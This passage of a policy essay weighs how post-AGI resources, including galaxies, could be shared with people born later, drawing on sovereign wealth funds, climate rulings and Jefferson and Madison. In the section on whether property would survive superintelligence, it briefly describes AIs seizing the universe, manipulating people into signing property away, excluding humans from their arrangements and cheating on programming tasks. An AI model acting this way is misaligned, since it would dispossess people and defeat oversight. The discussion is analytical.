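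The logarithmic assumption allows a rough test of this. Suppose each of ten billion people alive now could have the energy output of two galaxies like the Milky Way. That is about 10^34 times as much energy as an average person uses today, or 34 tenfold increases, each adding the same value. Giving up 99.99 percent of the energy would remove four of these increases and leave 30, so each person would keep about 88 percent of the gain. This is close to Shulman and Bostrom's figure.

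The sacrifice is larger when there is less to divide. If people could use only the Sun's output, each person's equal share would be about 13 tenfold increases above what a person uses now. Someone who kept 0.01 percent of that share would preserve only about 70 percent of the gain, but would still have nearly a fifth of the energy that all of humanity uses now. Much of the argument's appeal therefore depends on reaching resources beyond the solar system.

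The argument fails for land on Earth. If present people kept 0.01 percent of it, each would have less than two square metres. It also fails in the example of 1,000 shares, where each present person would get a thousandth of a unit a year. A settlement could reasonably leave nearly all distant galaxies to people born later and let present people keep much larger shares of what they already use.

Someone can accept the argument without being sure that later people have equal claims. Leaving later people almost everything in space guards against wrongly ignoring those claims, and guaranteeing present people a small portion protects them if the case for later people turns out to be mistaken. But present people give up little of value this way only if resources lose most of their value to someone who already has plenty.

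### Lives that lengthen with resources

A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan disputes this, arguing that people soon have enough mansions but may never have enough years of life. If ageing no longer kills anyone, the energy a person owns could eventually determine how long they live. Someone with a thousand galaxies could then live about a thousand times as long as someone with one.

Shulman and Bostrom's own account of digital minds gives this objection some support. A digital mind can pay for more hardware and think faster, so it experiences more years of life in each calendar year. At low speeds, doubling the hardware roughly doubles the years it experiences. Each additional year costs more as the mind approaches the limits of the technology, but a mind that could not run any faster might still save energy to live longer.

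Suppose a full share of energy would support one person for 10 trillion years. A person who kept 0.01 percent of it would have a billion years, which is extremely long by present standards, but would give up the other 9,999 billion. If every year is equally valuable, that sacrifice is enormous. The 88 percent in the earlier calculation becomes 0.01 percent.

This would also change the best division of the 1,000 shares. If benefit is proportional to resources and all people have equal weight, every division produces the same total benefit. Giving everyone 2.5 shares does no more good than giving the 100 present people 10 each and later people nothing. If later people have even slightly less weight, the total is highest when present people get everything. The case for sharing would then have to rest on fairness rather than total benefit.

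It is far from clear, though, that a person's trillionth year would be worth as much to them as their next one. By then, their memories, character and projects might have changed so completely that little connected them to the person who received the share. Someone alive now would then have little more reason to save energy for that distant successor than for somebody else.

If extra years of life do keep their full value, they keep it for people born later too. Each year that a present person gains by holding more energy is a year that somebody born later cannot have. Shulman and Bostrom point out that owners of computers might routinely delete digital minds to make room for newer versions, and many minds capable of very long lives would then die young. Those minds would have a particularly strong claim to more time. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that present people would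 lose little by giving up most of the universe, but it is a poor reason to let them keep it.

### Enough for everyone

A settlement could also ensure that each person born later has enough, rather than focus on totals. Henry Shue developed a version of this idea for the climate in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993). Shue objected to cutting emissions simply wherever it cost least, because some people need their emissions to survive while others use theirs for luxuries. In *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition* (2019), Shue explains that this distinction was meant to stop carbon markets from pricing very poor people out of energy when they could afford only fossil fuels.

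In *Emissions Sufficientarianism*, Duus-Otterstrom (2024) separates a weak version of this view from a strong one. In the weak version, everyone may emit what they need, and some other rule divides whatever is left. Steve Vanderheiden would divide the remainder equally, while Simon Caney would auction it and spend the money on making the world fairer. In the strong version, nobody may emit more than they need.

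Duus-Otterstrom defends the strong version because nobody knows how long people will depend on fossil fuels. If present people use up the safe margin on luxuries, later people may have to choose between going without necessities and causing dangerous warming. Equal shares are hard to apply under this uncertainty, because calculating them requires knowing how many people will need one. By contrast, a person can usually tell whether a particular flight is a necessity without knowing the population in 2150.

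There is a strong argument for using little of an irreplaceable fuel after AGI until people know more about what later generations will need. The argument does not apply in the same way to starlight, because a star shines whether or not anyone collects its energy. Leaving that energy uncollected would save very little for people born later. People alive now could use the light, as long as doing so did not give them a permanent right to the star.

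The hardest part is deciding how much is enough. In some theories, people have enough when they can live a life of normal length, without serious impairment, as functioning members of their society. Others require a comfortable or satisfying life. For emissions, Duus-Otterstrom prefers the lower standard, because basic needs are a better excuse for harming others than comfort is.

After AGI, even the lower standard could require far more resources. If medicine ended ageing, a normal lifespan might have no obvious limit. If most people improved their minds with AI, anyone who hadn't might be unable to take part in society. Technology could also reduce the resources the standard requires. As *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition* notes, clean energy can now be as affordable as fossil fuel, so the poor need secure access to energy, which need not involve emissions. A settlement should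 likewise guarantee what people need a resource for, and revise how much of the resource it reserves for them as technology changes.

In the example, 400 people share 1,000 units a year after year 60. If each person needs 1 unit a year, the guarantee uses 400 units and leaves 600 for other purposes. If each needs 2, it uses 800. If each needs 2.5, it uses all 1,000, and the result is the same as equal shares.

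If people need 3 units each, there is enough for all 200 people in year 30 but not for all 400 in year 60. Minimising the total shortfall would not settle how to divide the units in year 60. Everyone could have 2.5 units, or 333 people could have 3 each while the other 67 had 1 unit between them, and the total shortfall would be 200 units either way. Minimising the number of people with less than 3 units would favour the second division, which seems much worse. Duus-Otterstrom suggests giving priority to the most basic needs, such as survival, when needs conflict. That would favour equal division here if everyone could survive on 2.5 units.

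Where there is enough for everyone, a guaranteed minimum would prevent the worst result of grandfathering and of equal shares for only those alive now, which is that a child can be born with a right to nothing. It would not require a discount rate or an estimate of how many people will ever live. It might also win public support more easily than full equality, since owners could keep most of what they had.

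However, a guarantee would not settle how to divide the rest. Suppose a settlement preserves existing holdings, except that it takes enough from the ten owners to give everyone born later 1 share. Each owner would fall from 82 shares to 72 in year 30 and to 52 in year 60, while the other present people would keep 2 shares each. Some philosophers think that inequality above the threshold does not matter. Others think that meeting the threshold is only the most urgent part of justice, and they could still object to a rule that gave an owner 52 times as much as a newborn.

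If the minimum left to people born later stayed fixed, growth would widen the gap between it and average income. If average income doubled every year, a minimum equal to the starting average would be about a thousandth of the average ten years later. A settlement could prevent this by defining the minimum as a fraction of average income, but its drafters would have to choose the fraction. A minimum set at 100 percent of the average would be an equal share.

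## Holding a share back for people born later

People born later can't look after a reserve until they exist, so a settlement that leaves something for them has to specify who holds it until then, who may use it, and what would make the holders give it up. The settlement could leave some resources undivided, put them in a public fund, or give each child capital at birth.

### Dividing space in stages

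Within 15 months of Columbus's return in March 1493, Spain and Portugal had agreed to divide the Americas between them, as *carving up the future* recounts. They had no maps, only accounts of one voyage to the Caribbean, and Columbus insisted until his death that he had reached Asia. People who divided the galaxies soon after the transition might know just as little about what they were dividing.

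The AI 2040 supplement on space considers dividing 10 percent of the resources now, 10 percent in a century, 10 percent in a millennium and so on. If each date were ten times as far off as the one before, people would divide the last tenth in ten billion years. A critic of the plan would instead divide space by distance. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light-years at the start, and a later competition or civic process would assign each further 1,000-light-year shell. If stars were evenly spread, the second region would contain seven times as many as the first. The Milky Way is a flat disc, so the real increase would be smaller, but nearly all of its stars would still be left for later rounds.

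Each new round could use a new list of claimants, so someone born in year 50 could share in the division of year 100. By then, people might also know more about which digital minds are conscious. If a few buyers had acquired most of the first tenth, the second could come with a ban on sales. But the first owners would keep what they had and could use it to win the next competition. The critic accepts that the rules would have to adjust for people who had used their resources to enhance themselves. One reader added that people could copy themselves in large numbers before each round, so the rules would also need to count a person and their copies as one claimant.

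Temporary terms can make an agreement easier to reach. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends that major new institutions lapse unless their members renew them. Its model is Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join, and permanent ones replaced them nine years later. A government that feared a bad deal over space might similarly accept a poor result for the first tenth if it could bargain again over the rest.

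*Liberalism Forever* (2026) is more sceptical of plans to postpone large decisions. It argues that the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would think carefully about its values before doing anything irreversible, sounds liberal but could become illiberal in practice. It also argues that democracies can keep correcting their errors in the far future. Staged release is open to the same criticism, because somebody would have to keep everyone out of the undivided nine tenths, perhaps for thousands of years. But democracies can correct only what their laws can reach, and probes sent to distant stars would soon be out of reach. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for those stars than for anything on Earth.

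### What it costs to leave resources idle

Suppose the settlement in the 1,000-share example entitles everyone to 2.5 shares, whenever they are born. The 100 people alive at the time take 250 shares, and the reserve holds 750. If nobody may use the reserve, 22,500 units of income go to waste before year 30 and another 15,000 between years 30 and 60. That is more than 60 percent of the resource's income over the 60 years.

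The settlement could instead lease the reserve to whoever is alive at the time and divide the income equally among them. Everyone would receive the same income as under an open list, but nobody would own the extra shares. To make room for a newborn, the settlement would end a lease, which is usually easier than taking someone's property. Leaseholders would still have a reason to campaign for longer leases.

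Waiting to use distant stars wastes much less. The Sun has about five billion years left, so leaving a similar star unused for a century would waste about one part in 50 million of its remaining light. The expansion of the universe also carries galaxies permanently out of reach, but the philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that this removes only about one part in five billion of the reachable universe each year. Waiting ten billion years would waste far more, since the Sun would have burnt out by then.

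Distance would also add to the delay. If people on Earth waited until year 1,000 to assign a star 1,000 light-years away, the news would not reach it until year 2,000. A fast probe could have reached the star a thousand years earlier, and something like the nightwatchman that Forethought describes would have to guard it until the news arrived.

Machines are the worst resource to leave idle. If total capital doubled every year and the reserve did not grow, the reserve's share of the total would fall by 99.9 percent in ten years. A reserve of capital therefore needs someone to invest it, which is the job of a public fund.

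### Norway's spending rule

Norway saves the state's income from oil and gas in a fund that invests abroad. According to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), the fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026. It held nearly 4 million kroner for each of Norway's about 5.6 million people.

Under a spending rule from 2001, the government may over time spend only what it expects the fund to earn after inflation. It set this at 4 percent a year at first and reduced it to 3 percent in 2017. If the fund earns a real return r, the government spends a fraction d, and the population grows at a rate n, the fund's value per person grows each year by roughly

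r − d − n

Norway's rule sets d equal to r, so without new oil money the fund keeps its total value but shrinks per person if the population grows. If the population grows about 2.3 percent a year, as in the example, a fund earning 4 percent could spend only about 1.7 percent a year and still be worth as much per person in year 60 as at the start.

Norwegian governments have mostly been restrained. When the limit was 4 percent, they rarely spent more than 3, as The Nordic Page's *New Record in Oil Money Spending in Norway* (2016) reports. They spent more than 3 percent in 2020, during the pandemic, which the rule allows in a crisis. For 2027 the government proposes spending 608.4 billion kroner, or 2.7 percent of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026).

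Even so, people alive now have come to depend on the money. Vigsnæs and Tjoflot (2026), in *Oljefondet veks i rekordfart*, note that a growing share of the national budget comes from the fund. Because the limit is a percentage of the fund's value, rising share prices let governments spend more without breaking the rule, and cutting back after a crash would be painful. In the third quarter of 2026, the fund lost 670 billion kroner, more than the government planned to spend in all of 2027. The rule is also only a political guideline, so parliament could vote to withdraw much more. It has held back largely because most parties agree that it should.

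A Norwegian baby benefits from the fund automatically because the money pays for public services, but has no personal share to sell, inherit or take abroad.

### Alaska's principal and dividend

Alaska protects its fund more strongly in law. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026) quotes the state constitution, which directs at least 25 percent of the state's mineral royalties and similar mineral income into the fund and allows the principal to be used only for investments. The fund's realised earnings go into a separate reserve. Board chair Jason Brune warned in the corporation's *APFC Releases 2025 Annual Report* (2025) that legislators can spend this reserve by a simple majority.

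The whole fund was worth $91.9 billion in June 2026, according to the corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). The protected principal was $59.4 billion, not counting unrealised gains, and the earnings reserve held about $18 billion. State law limits each year's withdrawal to 5 percent of the fund's average value over five earlier years, so one good year on the stock market does little to raise the limit. The average used for the current financial year was $79.9 billion, which allows a withdrawal of $4 billion. The fund now supplies about two thirds of the state's annual revenue.

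Jay Hammond, the governor who introduced the dividend, hoped it would give voters a personal reason to defend the fund. It largely did. In 1999, 83 percent of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government services. But in 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend. Alaska's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature and the governor set the dividend in the annual budget, even if an earlier law contains a formula for it.

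They have argued about it ever since. In 2022 the dividend and an energy payment totaled $3,284. In 2026 the legislature set the dividend at $1,000 and added $200 for energy, and nearly 600,000 Alaskans qualified (Newsroom America, *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). The 1982 dividend was also $1,000, but a dollar now buys less than a third of what it did then. The 2026 dividend uses only about 15 percent of the $4 billion, and most of the rest pays for government.

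Keithley (2026) argues in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* that cutting the dividend to fund government mainly hurts low- and middle-income households. Losing $1,000 matters much more to the middle fifth of American households, who receive about $1,300 a year in interest, dividends, rent and similar income, than to the richest fifth, who receive about $10,200.

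This dispute is between two ways of spending money on people alive now. People born later depend on legislators moving some earnings into the principal each year to offset inflation, a decision that gets much less attention. In the financial year that ended in June 2026, legislators approved no such transfer, although the corporation estimated that $1.5 billion was needed. In the same year, $3.8 billion left the fund for dividends and services. The $1.5 billion stayed in the earnings reserve, where a simple majority of legislators can spend it. If inflation were 2.5 percent a year and legislators never made the transfer, the existing principal would lose half its purchasing power in 28 years.

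Over its first half-century, the Alaska Permanent Fund has kept more of its earnings than it has paid out. By the end of 2025 it had earned $114.5 billion and paid 45 percent of that to people living at the time. Alaskan children, including those born in the qualifying year, can receive the dividend, but only if an adult applies for them.

### Capital given at birth

The United States has begun to give some newborns capital. The IRS's *Trump Accounts Contribution Pilot Program* (2026) describes a payment of $1,000 for each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028 who has a Social Security number. The IRS says the money goes into funds that track American share prices and that the child generally can't withdraw it before the year they turn 18.

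In October 2026, the Treasury finished automatically enrolling every eligible child under 18 in an account, but a parent or guardian still has to claim the account and separately request the $1,000 payment. By early December, about 1.7 million children had received the money, roughly a quarter of those eligible, according to a Wall Street Journal estimate in EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026). In a September survey, only 55 percent of eligible parents had heard of the accounts. Similarly, when Maine required parents to apply for grants for newborns, only about 40 percent of newborns received them.

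From 2005, Britain gave vouchers worth at least £250 to children born since September 2002. If parents did not open an account within a year, the government opened one for the child. A new government stopped the scheme for children born after 2 January 2011. By 2024, about 670,000 young adults had not claimed accounts they were old enough to use, often because they did not know they had them.

Money in an account that a child already owns is safer than an earmarked sum in a public fund, because a government that wants it has to take it from a named person. This doesn't protect children born later. Both schemes cover only children born within set dates, so a British child born in 2012 received nothing, and an American child born in January 2029 will receive nothing unless Congress extends the payments.

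A fixed sum would be a poor way to share durable resources after AGI, because rapid growth would soon make a new child's $1,000 tiny compared with what earlier children's $1,000 had grown into. To treat earlier and later children alike, the government would have to give each child a fraction of total wealth, funded by a reserve or a regular tax. Children who could sell their capital at 18 might also sell it for too little, as many Russians did with their privatization vouchers.

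### Who controls the capital

Trammell and Ho compare proposals for sharing wealth after AGI by how much control they give citizens over capital. Gifts from rich people give the least, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on them. A basic income gives citizens little control beyond their votes, which can influence how the state taxes and regulates companies. With a public fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder, and it keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad. If citizens own shares personally, they can vote as shareholders and collect dividends without relying on the state. Citizens would have the most control if each owned some machines and could switch them off, much as workers can now go on strike.

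Greater control could help people who might otherwise lose their income. One argument is that democracy and the welfare state grew partly because elites needed workers, so a basic income might not survive once elites no longer need them. One reply is that rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. But none of this automatically helps someone born after the capital has been distributed.

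| Arrangement | Who controls the capital | What a newborn receives |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts from the rich | The owners | Whatever the owners choose to give |
| Basic income | The owners, subject to tax and regulation | An income, if the law covers people from birth |
| Public fund | The state | A stake in the common fund, but no property of their own |
| Personal capital | Each citizen | Nothing, unless the state has more capital to give out |
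| Personal capital with off switches | Each citizen, including the power to stop production | Nothing, with the same exception |

A public fund provides for newborns more reliably than a single distribution of personal capital, although it gives present citizens less control. The fund can add a new recipient without buying back assets. If people did not die, personal capital would never return to the state, so the state would have to tax existing owners to provide for each new child.

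The proposals rarely address people born later directly. Trammell and Ho compare the schemes' effects on citizens in general, without treating people born later as a separate group. The citizen's dividend in *Introducing Plan A* would avoid the problem of a fixed $1,000, because it rises with the world's computing power. But it is only an income, so people born later would still miss the early years of investment.

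In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed that large companies give a national fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their value every year. The fund would also receive a 2.5 percent tax on private land. Each year it would distribute shares and cash to all citizens over 18, giving them both capital and income.

Because the levy never ends, latecomers would gradually catch up. Suppose the adult population stays the same size, nobody sells shares, and companies pay the levy by issuing new ones. Someone who joined 30 years late would have about two thirds as many shares by year 60 as someone who joined at the start, and nearly 90 percent as many by year 90. If the state instead distributed everything once, the latecomer would never catch up. Under the levy, a child would still wait 18 years for a first payment, which is a long time if the economy doubles every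 year.

### The German climate ruling

All these arrangements depend on governments that could decide to spend the reserve. In *Neubauer v. Germany* (2021), the German Federal Constitutional Court considered whether a constitution can stop people from using up too much of a shared resource too soon. Luisa Neubauer, a young climate activist, and other complainants challenged a 2019 law that required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 55 percent from their 1990 level by 2030. The law set yearly limits up to 2030 but left the government to set later ones in 2025.

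A government advisory council had estimated that Germany could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards. This was Germany's share, by population, of a global budget that gave a 67 percent chance of keeping warming below 1.75°C. The yearly limits would have allowed emissions of about 6 billion tonnes by the end of 2030, leaving less than 1 billion for later years. At the average rate for 2020 to 2030, that would have lasted less than two years.

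The court reasoned that almost everything people do still causes emissions, directly or indirectly. The constitution obliges the state to limit climate change, so if little of the budget remained in 2031, the state might have to restrict people's lives severely. Allowing generous emissions now therefore already threatened people's freedom later, and the legislature had to spread the burden fairly over time. It could not let one generation use most of the budget with little hardship and leave the next to make drastic cuts.

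The order was modest. It required the legislature to set out by the end of 2022 how emissions would fall after 2030, but it left the 2030 target in place, partly because estimates of the budget were so uncertain. The legislature acted within a few months and went further than it had to. It raised the required emissions cut for 2030 to 65 percent, added one of 88 percent for 2040, and moved the deadline for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. In 2024 it loosened the law by ending the binding yearly limits for individual sectors, such as transport.

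Later courts have accepted parts of the reasoning. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights criticised Switzerland for having no national carbon budget or comparable limit, and stressed that generations should share the burden fairly. South Korea's Constitutional Court came closest to the German ruling in August 2024. It found the country's climate law inadequate for lacking binding targets for 2031 to 2049, and gave the legislature until the end of February 2026 to correct this. The German court itself, however, refused in January 2022 to hear complaints against several of the country's states, because federal law had not given any state its own emissions budget.

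A similar argument could apply to a settlement after AGI that let present people use most of a store of fuel. It would be harder to apply to a settlement that gave present people all the stars, because the transfer itself would use up very little. Future people would be unfree because others owned the stars, and a court would have to decide whether the constitution limited that ownership.

### Who could sue for people born later

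The German court held that people who have not been born do not yet have fundamental rights. The state has a duty to protect future generations, but this duty does not give any individual a right to sue. The complaints succeeded because the complainants expected to be alive after 2030 and face the restrictions themselves. The European court similarly held that states owe their legal obligations under the human rights convention to people currently alive.

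The young complainants and people born later had a shared interest in a larger budget after 2030. After AGI, people alive and people born later might not share an interest in this way. If the settlement put part of the resources in a reserve, everyone alive could gain by dividing it among themselves. Since they would not be harmed, they might have no grounds for a complaint, and the people who would lose could not yet make one.

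A settlement would therefore need to give someone the power to sue for people born later. Courts already appoint guardians to represent unborn heirs in disputes over family trusts. The Philippine Supreme Court went further in *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993) by letting a group of children challenge logging licences on behalf of themselves and generations yet unborn. The ruling allowed the case to proceed but did not cancel any licences. A guardian of a reserve would also need a clear standard to enforce. The German court could compare yearly limits with a budget in tonnes, so a settlement should state the reserve's size and release dates just as precisely.

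Some governments have created similar guardians and later weakened them. In 2001 Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations, who could demand information and ask for time to comment on bills. It did not replace him when his term ended in 2006, and later abolished the post. Hungary created an independent commissioner in 2008 and a few years later made the position part of a general ombudsman's office. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016, who can review public bodies' work and make recommendations but cannot overrule them. If people alive now can dismiss a guardian, its position is least secure when it protects something they want to spend.

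Trustees can also lose a fund through bad investments. The Pacific island of Nauru earned a fortune by mining phosphate and put part of it in trusts for when the phosphate ran out. The trusts were worth more than A$1 billion at their peak. Heavy borrowing, reckless spending and investments such as a failed London musical about Leonardo da Vinci consumed most of the money, and by 2004 creditors were seizing the country's properties in Australia. By then most of the phosphate was gone too. Stars would be safer than a portfolio of businesses because trustees cannot easily destroy them, but trustees could still lease them too cheaply or pledge them for loans.

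Trustees might also hold the reserve too long. If they controlled most of the galaxy, each release would reduce their power, and they could always find a reason to wait for better information. AI trustees might resist bribery and remember the original terms for thousands of years, but people alive at the transition would still have written their instructions.

Fixed release dates would reduce this danger, as would giving people born after the settlement a growing say in choosing the trustees. In the example, those born in year 30 could start electing some of the trustees in year 48, when they turn 18. They would still have a reason to keep the reserve from the 200 people due to be born in year 60, so a separate guardian would have to represent that group until it could vote.

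## Whether the division would last

Release dates and guardians can protect people born later only while those with real power obey the settlement. Even if everyone obeyed it, later generations might have good reasons to change it, because its drafters would have known little about what they were dividing.

The division that Spain and Portugal agreed on in 1494 did not last. They drew a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands without consulting the people who already lived in the lands they were dividing. France, England and the Netherlands had no part in the agreement and founded colonies wherever they could hold them. Portuguese settlers in Brazil moved far west of the line, and in 1750 Spain accepted most of what they had taken.

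### Whether property would survive superintelligence

Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI investor who founded Situational Awareness, has said he is saving money to buy entire galaxies, according to *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies* (Landymore, 2026). *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* acknowledges that others think property rights will not survive the transition.

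These sceptics point out that a title is an entry in a government database and has value only because a state will use force to uphold it. The Aztecs were extremely rich, but the Spanish had more military power and took their gold. A superintelligent AI would be more powerful than any state. It could keep the universe for itself or hand it over to people who might later replace the AI with another one. It might not have to break the law, since it could probably persuade people to sign their property away.

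Having many AIs might not make the division last. They might respect one another's property to avoid destructive fights, as countries often do, but they would not need to include humans in the arrangement. Even an AI that cared about everyone would have little reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when AGI arrived.

Defenders of property rights accept that nobody will own anything if AIs pursue their own goals. But AI companies train their models to follow written specifications, which could continue to require them to obey the law and serve their users. A superintelligence that did so might leave courts and markets running. The executives, shareholders and officials who approved its instructions would mostly be rich people who don't want to abolish property, and the transition might be too quick for anyone to organise a revolution.

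The sceptics reply that models sometimes cheat on programming tasks despite their training, so they may not follow a specification when much more is at stake. Even an obedient AI would protect property only as long as the people who controlled its instructions wanted it to. A company's chief executive could try to change those instructions secretly, though this would be difficult because many skilled employees would have to keep quiet, and safety researchers have left AI companies over much less. The AI Futures Project predicted in an earlier scenario that a race to superintelligence would end in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, either of which would end the settlement.

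The sceptics are right that existing titles will not survive automatically. Their argument is weaker against a settlement that governments deliberately build into AI systems, because AIs powerful enough to cancel a division could also enforce one. Enforcing equal shares or a reserve would not obviously be harder for them than enforcing existing titles. If property rights collapsed, the child born in year 50 would have no title to lose under grandfathering, but could lose any reserve that a settlement had set aside for them.

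Some legal scholars propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for harm. AIs that gained more from trade than from conflict would then have a reason to uphold the law. That reason might disappear once people had nothing the AIs wanted. Letting AIs own property would also add them to those claiming a share of the resources.

### What a galaxy might cost

If property rights did survive, galaxies might be surprisingly cheap. One rough estimate from early 2026 starts from the amount of ordinary matter within reach, which is about 20 billion times as much as the Milky Way contains. The world's assets are worth about $500 trillion. If buyers would give up a fraction f of those assets for all the galaxies, the price of each is

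f × $500 trillion / 20 billion = f × $25,000

If people spent all their assets on galaxies, the price would be $25,000 each, which is the upper limit. Counting only the $260 trillion that people could readily invest gives $13,000. The lower limit is $250, if people spent 1 percent of all assets. Each price is the amount someone would have to invest today, at the average rate of growth, to afford a galaxy when galaxies go on sale. A person with average wealth, about $60,000, could buy two or three at the highest price and 240 at the lowest. However, most people might not be able to invest at the average rate, and the estimate is only a guess.

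The lower limit depends on the prediction that if all the galaxies sold for less than 1 percent of the world's wealth, whoever was in power 1,000 years later would call the sale unfair and reverse it, or shoot down the buyers' probes.

Fear of a reversal would push prices down. A buyer who would pay $25,000 for a galaxy they were sure to keep might pay only $5,000 for one they had an 80 percent chance of losing. The low price would make the sale look even less fair. So $250 is not a firm floor. A lower price would suggest that hardly anyone wanted galaxies, or that buyers did not expect to keep them. A higher price would do little for people born later, because the money would go to sellers alive at the time.

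Later rulers might also act too late to recover distant galaxies. A probe travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light would be 990 light-years away 1,000 years after launch, and a laser beam sent after it then would take 99,000 years to catch up. The rulers could much more easily punish owners who had stayed on Earth.

### The power that people born later might have

People born later cannot bargain over a settlement, but they may be able to overturn it. In the example of 1,000 shares, they make up 300 of the 400 people by year 60. Once they can all vote, they could cancel the original division, perhaps with help from the 90 present people who started with few shares.

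People born later might be less patient with inequality than voters are now. A reader of *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* points out that people defend inequality partly because they think it rewards hard work and partly because they hope to become rich themselves. After AGI, neither reason would persuade someone who owned nothing and could not get rich by working.

The risk that a later majority will take their shares gives owners a selfish reason to leave some for people born later. If an owner with 82 shares sees a 30 percent chance of losing them all, the owner would expect to keep about 57. A secure holding of 60 would be better, and if all ten owners accepted that, they would free 220 shares for people born later.

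However, owners will make this concession only if they think people born later could become strong enough to threaten them. After AGI, governments would no longer need people as workers or soldiers, and ten owners with 82 percent of the energy might also control most of the AIs. Another reader of the essay warns that rich people can use their wealth to change the law in their favour, which makes inequality grow further. If the owners did not age, they might also stay in power indefinitely. Fear of a later revolt would therefore give people born later the least protection under the settlements that left them weakest.

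### Jefferson's nineteen years

Whether later people should be free to undo a settlement is a separate question. In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and keep what it yields, but not destroy it. He argued that an owner's land returns to society when the owner dies, and that the owner's children can inherit it only because the law allows it.

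Jefferson argued that one generation cannot bind the next to its debts, because it could then spend the income from land that no longer belonged to it. He imagined that earlier French kings had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest equalled all the rent in France, and concluded that living French people would not have to surrender their country to the lenders. A settlement that made everyone born later pay rent to the first owners for every acre and star would put them in much the same position as French people forced to honour that debt.

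Using a French mortality table, Jefferson calculated that half the adults alive on any given day would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every public debt, law and constitution should expire after that time, when most of the adults who could have agreed to it were dead. Enforcing it any longer would be "an act of force and not of right". He applied the same reasoning to hereditary offices, perpetual monopolies and permanent grants of land. Someone who had paid for such a privilege had bought "what the seller had no right to convey". On this view, someone who paid a fair price for a galaxy would still have no lasting right to keep it from people born later.

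Jefferson considered the objection that later people could repeal laws they disliked. He thought repeal was much harder than letting a law expire, because bribery, factions and unequal representation could block it. Most Alaska Native village corporations have been slow to admit people born later, which supports his view.

Jefferson's calculation depends on most of the original adults dying, so it fails if people stop dying. A settlement could instead expire once most adults were people who had been too young to take part in it or not yet born when it was made. If adulthood begins at 21, the age Jefferson used, people born later would be exactly half of the adults in the example by year 51 and three quarters by year 81.

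Owners who never die could also argue that the earth belongs to the living and is therefore still theirs, but a child born in year 50 is living too. Jefferson thought each generation had the same rights over the soil as the one before, which suggests that generations living at the same time should share it.

### Madison's reply

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison answered that nature gives the living only the earth in its natural state. If they benefit from improvements that the dead made, they owe it to the dead to respect the wishes that came with those improvements. This is a good reason to respect claims to solar collectors and AI systems, but it does not support a claim to a distant star that nobody has improved.

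Madison also thought that a generation could fairly leave debts for benefits that outlast it, such as the defeat of an invader, as long as the debts did not exceed the value of what it passed on. Under this test, people who handed on AGI and a cure for ageing could charge later generations a great deal, but that does not seem to justify permanent ownership of everything within reach.

His practical objections were stronger. If all laws expired at once, most property rights would expire with them, and people who wanted to renew the old titles would fight those who wanted new ones. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and people would have less reason to work on it. The confusion would also favour the shrewdest people.

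Rapid growth would greatly reduce the value owners lose if their shares expire, as long as the resource yields something soon. If investors can earn 5 percent a year elsewhere, a permanent share that yields one unit a year is worth 20 units, while a share that expires in 19 years is worth about 12. If investors can double their money every year, the permanent share is worth one unit and the 19-year share is worth almost exactly the same. But a 19-year share in a star 1,000 light-years away would yield nothing, because it would expire long before any probe arrived.

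Madison argued that people silently consent to laws they do not oppose. Without this assumption, he thought, everyone who came of age would have to accept each law separately, including majority rule. But the child born in year 50 might object, and silence would be weak evidence of consent from someone who had nowhere else to go. Madison accepted Jefferson's principle as "a salutary curb on the living generation", even though he rejected a universal time limit.

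### Control by the dead

English courts had limited owners' control of property after death long before Jefferson wrote. Judges developed the rule against perpetuities from the Duke of Norfolk's Case of 1682. The traditional rule invalidates a future interest in property unless it is certain to take effect or fail no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when it was created. A landowner could leave a farm to a living daughter for life and then to her children, but could not dictate who would receive it 200 years later.

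The London merchant Peter Thellusson, who died in 1797, left most of his fortune to accumulate until every son, grandson and great-grandson alive at his death had died. The courts upheld his will, but in 1800 Parliament restricted such accumulations. Lawsuits and poor management used up much of what the fund earned before his heirs divided it in 1859.

Many lawmakers have since relaxed the rule. South Dakota abolished it in 1983, and Florida lets new trusts last up to 1,000 years. England has replaced the traditional formula with a fixed period of 125 years for most new trusts. If people stopped ageing, a fixed period would still limit how long a trust could last, but the traditional rule would let a trust continue for as long as any of the people it named stayed alive.

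The rule against perpetuities could also harm the people it is meant to protect. A private trust set up to give shares to people born 60 years from now would fail the rule's traditional test, because everyone now alive could in theory die more than 21 years before then. Charitable trusts can generally last forever, and a reserve for people born later would need a similar exemption.

### Commitments that expire

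The philosopher William MacAskill, writing for Forethought, worries that AGI could make commitments binding forever. MacAskill would therefore require major new laws to be renewed, perhaps every 20 years, as Forethought recommends for institutions. Laws and institutions could also lapse once computers had done a certain amount of work, which might suit digital minds that experienced centuries in 20 years. MacAskill thinks temporary rules make most sense where nobody yet knows the right answer, as with the rights of AIs and the use of space.

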